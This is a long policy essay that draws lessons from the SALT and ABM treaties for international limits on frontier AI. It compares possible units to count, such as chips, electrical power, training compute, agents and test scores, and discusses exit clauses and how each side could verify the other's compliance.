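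The freeze therefore left the Soviet Union with nearly 40 per cent more launchers than the United States. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from that month, explains that the United States accepted this because it had no plans for more land-based missiles, its next submarine missile was not due until the 1980s, and its only active programme was for a new kind of warhead that the agreement did not restrict. The Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The freeze stopped that expansion without stopping any American programme. It also left out heavy bombers, of which the United States had 574 and the Soviet Union 156 in 1978.

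The Soviet delegation also objected to the numbers, pointing out that America's NATO allies had missile submarines too. It claimed the right to add Soviet submarines if the allies built more. The American delegation rejected the claim, and both sides repeated their positions on the day of signing.

The two sides also failed to agree on what a "heavy" missile was, although the agreement forbade converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The American delegation stated its own definition, but the Soviet Union never accepted it and was not bound by it. The Soviet Union later angered American critics by replacing some of its light missiles with the RS-18, which was considerably larger and carried six warheads.

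American officials regarded the freeze as temporary. Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls it "essentially a holding action", meant to limit offensive weapons while the two sides negotiated a fuller treaty.

### Why the two sides limited their defences

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a regional shield, according to the official commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. A 1974 protocol, reproduced in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), limited each country to one area. The Soviet Union kept its area around Moscow, and the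 United States kept one around a missile field in North Dakota, whose defences it shut down in 1976.

The American argument for limiting missile defences was that they are worth most to the side that attacks first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and 200 perfect interceptors. If one side fires everything, the other's interceptors stop 200 missiles and 800 get through, so the defence hardly helps. But if the attacker first destroys 850 of its rival's missiles on the ground, the rival can fire back only 150, and the attacker's interceptors can stop them all. Limiting defences still seems perverse, since interceptors kill nobody. In 1967 Premier Kosygin told Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral!" ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* takes the exchange from the historian Hal Brands.

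A government facing a missile defence would have reason to fire early in a crisis, or to build many more missiles in peacetime to ensure enough got through. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty reduced both temptations by leaving each side open to retaliation.

The two governments tried to block the obvious ways around the limits. They banned interceptors with several independently guided warheads, rapid reloading, and defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. They agreed not to upgrade anti-aircraft missiles for use against long-range missiles. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar in the interior could guide interceptors. The two sides also agreed to discuss specific limits on defences based on "other physical principles" if such systems appeared in the future.

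### How MIRVs escaped

The freeze did not limit the American programme to develop MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads and releases them one by one towards different targets. The United States first flight-tested MIRVs in August 1968 and deployed the first Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, in 1970. The Soviet Union began flight tests in 1973 and deployed MIRVs from about 1975.

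During SALT I, each government proposed a MIRV ban that the other was sure to dislike. The Americans proposed to ban testing and deployment, with inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union had not yet tested MIRVs, so a test ban would have kept it from developing a reliable one, while the Americans already had their test results. Moscow proposed to ban production and deployment without inspections. That would have halted the main American programme while Soviet engineers went on testing, and satellites could not have verified the production ban because they cannot see inside a nose cone.

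Each side could say that it had offered a ban and the other had refused, a point made in the American briefing notes. But Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, wrote in memoirs quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2009) that Washington deliberately attached inspections it knew Moscow would refuse. He also recalled Kissinger joking that it was clever of the Soviets to propose banning something only the Americans had.

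An American document from the time, now in the National Security Archive, supports Dobrynin. When Moscow renewed its offer in Helsinki in November 1970, the US General Advisory Committee on arms control suggested adding a ban on flight tests, which it thought American sensors could monitor well enough. The committee also pointed out that Washington had never proposed a test ban without on-site inspection. A MIRV ban that the United States could check was therefore probably possible in 1970, but nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted it. A test ban then would still have left the Americans with the only tested MIRVs.

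After both sides signed the freeze, the United States kept its launcher numbers steady but raised its warhead numbers. By 1978 it had 550 silos for Minuteman III. With three warheads per missile instead of one, they held 1,650 warheads instead of 550. The other 504 land-based missiles had one warhead each, so the total on land rose from 1,054 to 2,154 without any new silos. The increase at sea was even larger. The United States had 496 submarine launchers for missiles with MIRVs, which would have carried 4,960 warheads at ten per missile, a typical load for Poseidon.

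When the Soviet Union caught up, its larger missiles could carry more warheads. This worried Washington because MIRVs make it easier to destroy an opponent's missiles in a first strike. If an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo, it must use two single-warhead missiles to destroy one enemy missile. With ten warheads on each missile, it can destroy five silos per missile, so 211 missiles would be enough for all 1,054 American silos. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office writes that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have wiped out the best American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. The United States would not have been defenceless, since it also had submarines and bombers, but the fear of surprise attack that arms control was meant to reduce had grown.

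In 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". But Michael Krepon wrote in Arms Control Wonk (2016) that Kissinger and the other main participants knew perfectly well what would follow. Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted MIRVs to restore American superiority and underestimated how fast the Soviet Union would build its own. These accounts could both be true, since officials may have foreseen Soviet MIRVs but expected them much later.

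Once both sides had MIRVs, banning them was much harder. Potter (1977) explained that inspectors would have to get close to a missile with a radiation detector to be confident that it no longer carried several warheads, and neither superpower was likely to let them. In 1990, twenty years after refusing to ban MIRVs, the United States proposed banning multiple-warhead missiles carried on trucks or rail cars, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The 1993 START II treaty would have removed MIRVs from all land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

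### SALT II

SALT II was meant to replace the freeze with equal limits. Ford and Brezhnev settled the main numbers at Vladivostok in November 1974, but Carter and Brezhnev did not sign the treaty until June 1979. The treaty (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979) sets an overall ceiling with three smaller ceilings inside it. The last two columns add up the numbers each government declared on the day of signing.

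| What counted | Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 from 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Launchers for missiles with MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| Launchers for missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Land-based launchers for missiles with MIRVs | 820 | 550 | 608 |

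The overall ceiling would have required the Soviet Union to remove 254 launchers or bombers and the United States 33. The ceilings on MIRVs would have required no reductions. The Soviet Union could still have added 212 land-based launchers for missiles with MIRVs. At six warheads each, those missiles would have carried another 1,272 warheads.

SALT II put some limits on missile quality. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already tested on that type, and the United States promised to keep Minuteman III at three warheads, although it had tested the missile with seven. Each side could introduce one new type of light land-based missile, with at most ten warheads. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, weight or payload differed from an existing one by more than five per cent.

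Because it was difficult to see inside a missile, a counting rule treated every launcher for a given type of missile as a MIRV launcher, whatever was inside it, if the side had ever tested that type with MIRVs.

After the invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay its vote on the treaty, and each government kept to the unratified terms as long as the other did. In 1982 President Reagan, who thought SALT seriously flawed, promised not to "undercut" it on the same condition (Reagan Library (1986)). In 1985 he had a missile submarine dismantled to stay within the limits, though many officials wanted only to put it in dry dock, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Criticized, Praised for Compliance on SALT*.

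By 1986 Washington was accusing Moscow of violations. The Americans called the SS-25 a forbidden second new type of missile, while Moscow called it an improved version of an old one. In May 1986 Reagan said he would no longer be bound by the SALT limits, and in November the Air Force finished fitting cruise missiles to its 131st B-52 bomber, which put the United States over the 1,320 ceiling. Poindexter's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* includes a draft press statement announcing that the country had "passed out of technical observance of SALT II". The treaty would have expired in December 1985 even if the Senate had approved it.

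### What SALT achieved

Scholars disagree about whether SALT stabilized the rivalry or mainly shifted it to other areas. On the first view, the agreements ended the race in launchers and made each side's forces easier for the other to predict. If the Soviet Union had kept adding 200 land-based missiles a year after 1972, it would have had about 1,000 more by 1977. Instead, it had fewer than in 1972. But Moscow may have planned to stop anyway once it had caught up, and it spent heavily on better missiles for its existing silos.

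John Maurer and Brendan Green argue that American leaders used arms control to compete, limiting numbers, where the Soviet Union was strong, but not quality, where the United States was stronger. Brands's history, as ChinaTalk retells it, supports part of this. With numbers capped, American advances such as stealth aircraft and precise conventional weapons counted for more by the 1980s. But Brands also thinks the Johnson administration's early moves towards talks reflected a real change of mind, a recognition that safety might require choosing stability over advantage.

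Reagan complained that SALT II had allowed an enormous Soviet build-up that weakened the United States. Most Western experts still saw a rough balance, because the United States was ahead in submarines, bombers and cruise missiles, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Understanding the forces behind the SALT II controversy*.

The evidence supports both SALT's defenders and its critics more than either side admits. The launcher limits held and saved both countries the cost of building many more silos. But both countries put that money and engineering into warheads and accuracy, which, on land-based missiles, made a first strike more tempting. There is a stronger case that the ABM Treaty steadied the rivalry, because it limited both missile defenses and many of their likely substitutes.

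### The best time for a limit

In 1972 the Soviet Union had a few dozen interceptors around Moscow and the United States was still building its first site. Neither had a working national defence to give up or depended on a lead in defences. By contrast, the United States had finished testing MIRVs and was already deploying them in its silos. This suggests that a limit is easiest to agree on before anyone has fielded a capability and before one side has a lead it wants to keep.

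Besides the difference in timing, missile defences in 1972 were expensive and probably would not have worked against a large attack, whereas MIRVs were cheap and effective. Governments are more willing to give up weapons they doubt will work. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, though Dobrynin's account of Kissinger's joke suggests that the American lead did matter.

The right time to negotiate a limit is harder to identify for AI than it was for MIRVs. The United States government ordered MIRVs, so it knew what they would do years before the first test, and other governments could watch the test flights. An AI company decides how much compute and data to use, trains the model, and then tests it to find out what it can do. Some abilities may become known only after release. Negotiators may therefore not know that a capability needs a limit until at least one company has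 it and may already be selling it.

AI also advances faster than Cold War weapons did. Just after the Geneva talks of May 2024, ChinaTalk estimated that a new capability usually took about a decade to reach the battlefield during the Cold War, while new AI capabilities arrived every few months. Fujimoto and Benz make a similar point in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), and add that it may be too early for AI arms control. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate. One recent estimate puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, Chinese developers would pass the American starting point early in a negotiation of that length, and by the end the two sides would be discussing different models from those they began with.

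The best time to ban some AI capabilities has probably passed. American companies already have agents that can break into other people's computers, and Bessent says attackers are using Chinese models. If such agents were banned now, neither side could be sure the other had got rid of them, which is the difficulty Potter described for MIRVs.

Limiting training compute would avoid the need to name capabilities in advance. But rising algorithmic efficiency would weaken such a limit, much as MIRVs weakened the limit on launchers.

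The "other physical principles" clause suggests another approach, in which the two governments could promise to consult whenever a test reveals a dangerous ability that their agreement does not mention. But the clause led to years of argument after the Reagan administration claimed in 1985 that it left the United States free to develop and test space-based defences using new technologies such as lasers. An AI version would need to state what a company may do with the model while the governments talk. It might allow further testing but not release.

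ChinaTalk calls it "absurd" to expect either side to restrain its own AI development before progress has visibly levelled off. The ABM Treaty is a partial counterexample, since both governments restricted missile defences while the technology was young and improving, though no company was earning large revenues from interceptors.

### Duration and exit

Each of the SALT agreements allowed a government to leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The government had to say what the events were, but the other side did not have to accept its reasons. The Interim Agreement ran for five years, and SALT II would have lasted until the end of 1985. The ABM Treaty had no end date, but the two sides were to review it every five years.

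In May 1972 the chief US negotiator, Gerard Smith, declared that failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could be grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty. The two sides missed that deadline, but the United States stayed in the treaty, and both sides kept observing the freeze after it expired.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and Russia renounced START II the next day. The last numerical limits on American and Russian nuclear forces, in the New START treaty, expired in February 2026. That treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments had already used.

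In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke examines how an agreement to limit AI should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the compute used to train a model, and that they would raise the cap in steps as the risks fell. Finke surveyed earlier treaties and found many rules for a state that wants to leave early, but no criteria for deciding that a treaty has done its job and should end.

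Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four standards: whether they track the danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. No condition scores well on all four. A fixed date is easy to check, but reaching it isn't evidence that AI has become safer, and companies could spend the last year preparing for it. A long period without serious AI accidents is weak evidence about more powerful models, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an accident. Progress in safety research tracks the danger best, but experts do not agree on how much would be enough.

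Finke therefore recommends putting the limits in place first and deciding later what would justify relaxing them. A new organisation would spend five years working out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

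The Interim Agreement, which is missing from Finke's survey, was built in much the same way, with a five-year term while the two sides negotiated something better. They kept to the freeze for years after it expired, which is mildly encouraging for temporary limits. But the replacement took seven years, and its limits on MIRVs were higher than the number either side had. A five-year AI agreement could similarly lead to terms that suit whatever companies have built in the meantime.

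The four-month notice period is meant to let members respond in time if a country outside the agreement buys enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would be free to respond by the time it opened, but only if they noticed the construction at the start. A short notice period also gives the other members less protection if one of them has been preparing to leave, and the six months in the SALT agreements would protect them better.

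Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country could build frontier AI, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, was fairly successful. But that treaty is a weak precedent for omitting the clause, because it also let a party leave on two years' notice, as Japan did in the 1930s.

The end of the five years may matter more than the notice period. Under Finke's proposal, a government that wanted to end the limits could refuse every set of conditions and then refuse an extension. The leading country would have the strongest reason to do this, as Washington had with MIRVs. A rule that kept the limits in force while talks continued would remove that option, but it might also deter the leading country from signing.

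## What a numerical limit on AI could count

The SALT negotiators counted missile launchers because a silo is large, expensive, impossible to move and has no use except launching missiles. Neither side had more than about 2,400 launchers on land and at sea. For a few years the total also roughly indicated how much damage each side could do, until MIRVs let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets. A numerical limit on AI needs a quantity with similar traits, and the candidates are chips, electrical power, the operations used in a training run, the number of frontier models, the number of agents running at once, and scores on capability tests.

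Some critics think the search for something to count is hopeless. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, write that countries compete over time on AI chips, model weights, engineers and electricity, and that none of these is "amenable to inspections or ceilings". (By their own account, the AI model Claude drafted most of that passage.) They add that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. This point about dual use is strong, because a missile silo had only one purpose. Their claim that nothing can be inspected or capped is too sweeping, since chips and power stations are physical things and several proposals would cap them. Their larger claim, that AI arms control is a category error, depends on politics as much as on what can be counted.

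### Chips and electrical power

An agreement could limit how many specialised AI chips each country has. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. A chip that works twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

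A country with more chips can train larger models and run more copies of them, so a chip count roughly tracks danger. But the same chips run customer-service software and search engines. A cap low enough to restrain the most dangerous projects would also restrain much of the computing industry.

Chip ownership also doesn't reliably show who uses the chips, because companies rent them over the internet. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents that found at least eleven organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. A treaty would have to count chips by user, but the user of a rented chip may change several times a day.

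Counting in H100-equivalents adjusts for faster chips but not for better methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 3. At that rate of algorithmic improvement, a training job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

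One advantage of limiting electrical power, measured in megawatts, is that large data centres are few and fixed in place, like missile silos. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. But a meter does not show what the electricity is used for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official American count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, enough to power some ten million H100s. Each generation of chips tends to do more work per watt, so a fixed power limit would permit more compute every few years. Developers could also spread a training run over several smaller sites.

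### Operations in one training run

Lawmakers and treaty drafters have mostly settled on counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one calculation such as a multiplication. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten million billion billion operations. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, so a limit can apply before a dangerous model exists.

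The total also says something about the result. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on one numerical scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and its GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then compared models of different sizes that one company had trained in the same way, and fitted a simple formula:

capability = *k* × ln(training operations) + *b*

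The first term means that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability. With their average *k* of 0.168, that amount is about 0.39, or a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second term, *b*, represents the quality of the training methods and data. When *b* rises, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, and a cap on compute does not limit this gain in algorithmic efficiency. They found that *b* rose by about 0.3 a year among leading models. Dividing 0.3 by *k* and taking the exponential shows that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

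Developers have other ways around a limit on a single training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and splitting a run across reporting boundaries. A company might train a model just under the limit and then improve it through several more runs, each also under the limit.

### Two states under the same cap

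Suppose two states accept the same cap on compute, and each uses the full amount for three years. Researchers in the first improve algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3 each year, the rate given in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Researchers in the second improve it by a factor of 6 each year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. A state's *effective compute* is its compute multiplied by its gains in efficiency. After three years the first state has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times its starting effective compute, and the second has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times. The second now has eight times as much effective compute as the first, although both have kept to the agreement and have the same number of chips.

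With *k* at 0.168, the formula makes an eightfold lead worth about 0.35 on the capability scale. Leading models have recently gained about 0.55 a year, so the lead amounts to between seven and eight months of progress. The estimated American lead over China is about the same size, so an equal cap could roughly double the American lead or wipe it out, depending on which country had the better methods. Neither government would know beforehand which would happen, and each would have reason to suspect the other of holding back a discovery.

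The two published rates describe the whole field, and nobody has measured separate rates for the United States and China. Researchers publish many of their methods and change employers, which should narrow any gap between the two countries, but companies have become more secretive about their best techniques, which should widen it.

The rates are very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates to get about 2.5 times. Ho and colleagues' range is much wider, from 1 to 50 times, mainly because *k* is estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, one of which gives a much higher rate than the others.

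| Annual rate used | Gain in one year | Gain after three years at constant compute |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Ho and colleagues' range | 1× (none) | 1× |
| Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 2.5× | 16× |
| *International AI Safety Report* | 3× | 27× |
| Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 6× | 216× |
| Top of Ho and colleagues' range | 50× | 125,000× |

A cap on compute would soon be meaningless if the findings at the bottom of the table are right, but it would keep capability from advancing if those at the top are right. Negotiators could not write a reliable correction factor into a treaty when the findings differ this much.

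Efficiency also improves unevenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured to one design change, the move from older language networks to the transformer that modern models use. That share is calculated on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute. A limit corrected for average progress would be badly wrong after another such change.

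The same study suggests that a strict cap might slow efficiency gains as well. At the tiny scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of new methods may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, against an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field. Many improvements seem to help only in large runs. But the strictest cap in recent proposals is a hundred million times that scale, so the effect might be slight in practice.

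### Models in use and agents at work

A limit on training does not restrict the compute used to run models afterwards, which specialists call *inference*. Inference matters more than it did a few years ago, because developers now get better answers by letting a model work longer on each question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats this change as an early sign that large training runs may become less important, and warns that its plan could become less effective if governments delay. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who favour building the means to halt frontier AI worldwide, list the implications of inference among the questions that still need research.

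Governments could instead limit how many agents each side runs at once. This number would track some dangers well, since a thousand agents can search for software flaws in a thousand places, and a company with many research agents has in effect a larger staff. Tadepalli argues that the supply of automated researchers depends on inference compute and how efficiently it is used, and compares efficiency gains to population growth.

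His comparison also shows how a country could run more agents without exceeding a limit on the chips that run them. In his main estimate, which uses a test of graduate-level science questions, the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, excluding hardware improvements. At that rate, a data centre that can run 10,000 agents today could run about 330,000 equally good ones in three years on the same chips.

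Counting agents directly would avoid that problem but create another, because agents are not a standard unit. An operator can make one agent work faster, or have it hand out tasks to temporary helpers that exist for a few seconds. The number of agents can also change quickly. Missiles with MIRVs carried a fixed number of warheads on any given day, but a company might run 2,000 agents in the morning and 50,000 by noon. A treaty could use the average number over a month, but that could miss a dangerous operation that lasted only an hour.

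### Numbers of models and test scores

A limit on the number of frontier models would be hard to define, even though only a few companies build them. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed meaning of "frontier AI". At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, governments and companies adopted a definition that covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under that definition, a country with five frontier models could stay within a limit of five by releasing a much stronger sixth, because the older models would no longer count.

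The number of models is also a poor measure of danger. A company can run a million copies of one model, and a limit might lead it to put all its compute into a single very capable system. Updates would cause arguments over whether a model was new, like the one over the Soviet SS-25 missile. The EU has already had to address a similar problem. Its guidelines treat smaller versions of a large model as general-purpose models if the original was one, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

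Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework in which certain capabilities trigger stronger security and tighter controls on deployment. A treaty could similarly forbid any model that exceeds a set score on a test of, for example, its ability to break into computer networks.

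A limit on benchmark scores would be hard to keep meaningful. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, after which the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Scores also depend on the model's instructions, the software around it and how long it may work, so a developer could try to stay below the limit by giving the model little time during testing. The tests also come after training, when the model already exists and somebody could steal it.

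A combined scale like that of Ho and colleagues avoids saturation by adding harder tests over time. But someone has to choose the tests, and they point out that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight without changing any questions. A delegation could exploit this to lower its own country's scores. A single score also doesn't show specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. A limit on overall capability might therefore permit a model that was unusually good at the dangerous task the limit was meant to prevent.

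### Thresholds in existing laws

Europe has the most experience with a compute threshold in force. The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models into two tiers. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the lower tier covers models that can generate language and were trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, regulators presume that a model poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties but does not stop anyone from building a larger model.

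Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when improvements in algorithms or hardware make this necessary. A developer can also contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk.

France and Germany soon wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who backed a revision, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although MLex journalists expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI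 model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

Part of the difficulty is that two trends require opposite corrections to the threshold. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models must keep raising the threshold, from 10²⁵ to about 1.25 × 10²⁷ after three years. Algorithmic efficiency has meanwhile improved perhaps threefold a year, so a regulator who wants to cover every model with a given dangerous ability must keep lowering it, to about 3.7 × 10²³ over the same period. The two resulting thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000. France and Germany's request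 suits the first purpose but would move the threshold in the wrong direction for the second.

The United States set a higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, for the narrower purpose of deciding which training runs had to be reported under a 2023 executive order. The order also covered computer clusters that could exceed 10²⁰ operations a second and had very fast internal connections. President Trump revoked it before either number became badly outdated.

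### What recent proposals would count

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an international agreement on AI. Four focus on methods of checking and set no numerical limit. The other four all set limits on compute, though at very different levels. They are the draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

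| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Processing speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP a second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP a second |

The strictest ban, proposed by Scher and colleagues, starts a thousand times lower than the loosest. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Their ban would rule out training some existing models again, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which they estimate took about 5 × 10²⁴.

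They set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model, which would partly close the fine-tuning loophole. They would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the banned level but only a week to reach the monitored one. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore easily break the reporting rule but would struggle to break the ban.

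The plan by Miotti and colleagues limits both computing speed and total operations. At its speed limit of 10¹⁹ operations a second, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take more than three years, so the speed limit would probably stop a developer long before the total did. Under Aguirre's speed limit, the same run would take about 116 days. A speed limit can also cover inference, because a computer performs operations in the same way whether it is training a model or running one. It does not stop better methods from making those operations more productive.

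### What a crude limit can still do

Training compute may be worth using as the unit of a limit until developers outgrow it. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 a year to the capability of leading models if training compute stayed constant, compared with a recent 0.55. A cap that held compute constant would therefore cut the pace of progress nearly in half. The plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5, so the cut might be as large as four-fifths or hardly noticeable. Finke says that a compute cap would not pause AI development, even if it were lower than what companies commonly use today.

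Past rates may also be a poor guide once AI systems do much of the research themselves. Tadepalli modelled whether progress could keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. For that to happen, AI would have to take over research tasks quickly enough, and each doubling of total research effort would have to at least double the efficiency of AI on those tasks. His best estimate for the second condition is 2.1 times, barely enough. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he warns against reading that as a probability. His model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a cap would create. Still, negotiators cannot assume that a constant cap would keep slowing progress.

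Governments could also reset the limit on a schedule. SALT II did something similar with its falling overall ceiling. If efficiency triples each year, a compute cap would have to fall by two-thirds annually to keep effective compute constant. Finke's plan would raise the cap instead, and a seemingly modest increase could permit a large jump in capability.

A fixed schedule would be only as good as its forecast of efficiency gains. If the cap fell by a factor of three each year while efficiency improved sixfold, effective compute would still grow eightfold in three years. If efficiency improved only 2.5-fold each year, the limit would tighten by about 40 per cent over the same period, and companies would complain with some justification. A common schedule also wouldn't close the gap between the two states in the worked example, because both caps would fall together and the second state would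 still be eight times ahead.

A falling limit also affects smaller and smaller computers. If the limit started at 10²⁴ operations and fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would reach 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 H100s can finish a run of that size in a week. Scher and colleagues worry that this would end with governments monitoring home computers, which they consider undesirable even if it worked. They propose restricting research on more efficient methods instead. This would be much more intrusive than anything in SALT, which let engineers improve missiles in most respects.

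Limits on conduct and release avoid some of these difficulties because they need no ceiling. A government could require companies to test a new model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights, or forbid them to test hacking skills on a machine with internet access. Such rules apply equally to small, efficient models and large, wasteful ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down and asked for third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would add rules about customers, arguing that existing frameworks set out what developers must do as models become more capable but barely cover who may use those capabilities.

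Compute could still decide which models get the closest attention, as in Europe. A threshold that triggers an inspection can flag harmless models fairly often without much harm, since their developers lose some time and can contest the decision. Missing a dangerous model is worse, so a government would also want the power to order tests on models below the threshold when it has reason to worry. The EU already has such a power, because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its compute.

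## How each side could check the other's compliance

The European Commission can demand documents from any company that sells a large AI model in Europe. The United States and the Soviet Union had no such power over each other in 1972, and the United States and China have none now. Rivals that agree to a limit need another way to show that both are keeping it, and the superpowers found one that didn't require letting inspectors into either country.

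### Watching from outside

American researchers worked hard on ways to check an agreement without entering Soviet territory, according to the State Department account in Atomic Archive. The solution was *national technical means*, the treaties' phrase for a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors. In both SALT I agreements, the two sides agreed to rely on these to check compliance. They also promised not to interfere with each other's sensors, for instance by blinding a satellite, and not to use deliberate concealment to defeat them.

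Moscow had treated American aerial spying as a hostile act and shot down a U-2 spy plane over its territory in 1960. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting national technical means, such as spy satellites. They also note that the treaty banned everything it did not list as permitted. This made compliance easier to check, because a single missile-defence site in the wrong place was a violation, however many others existed.

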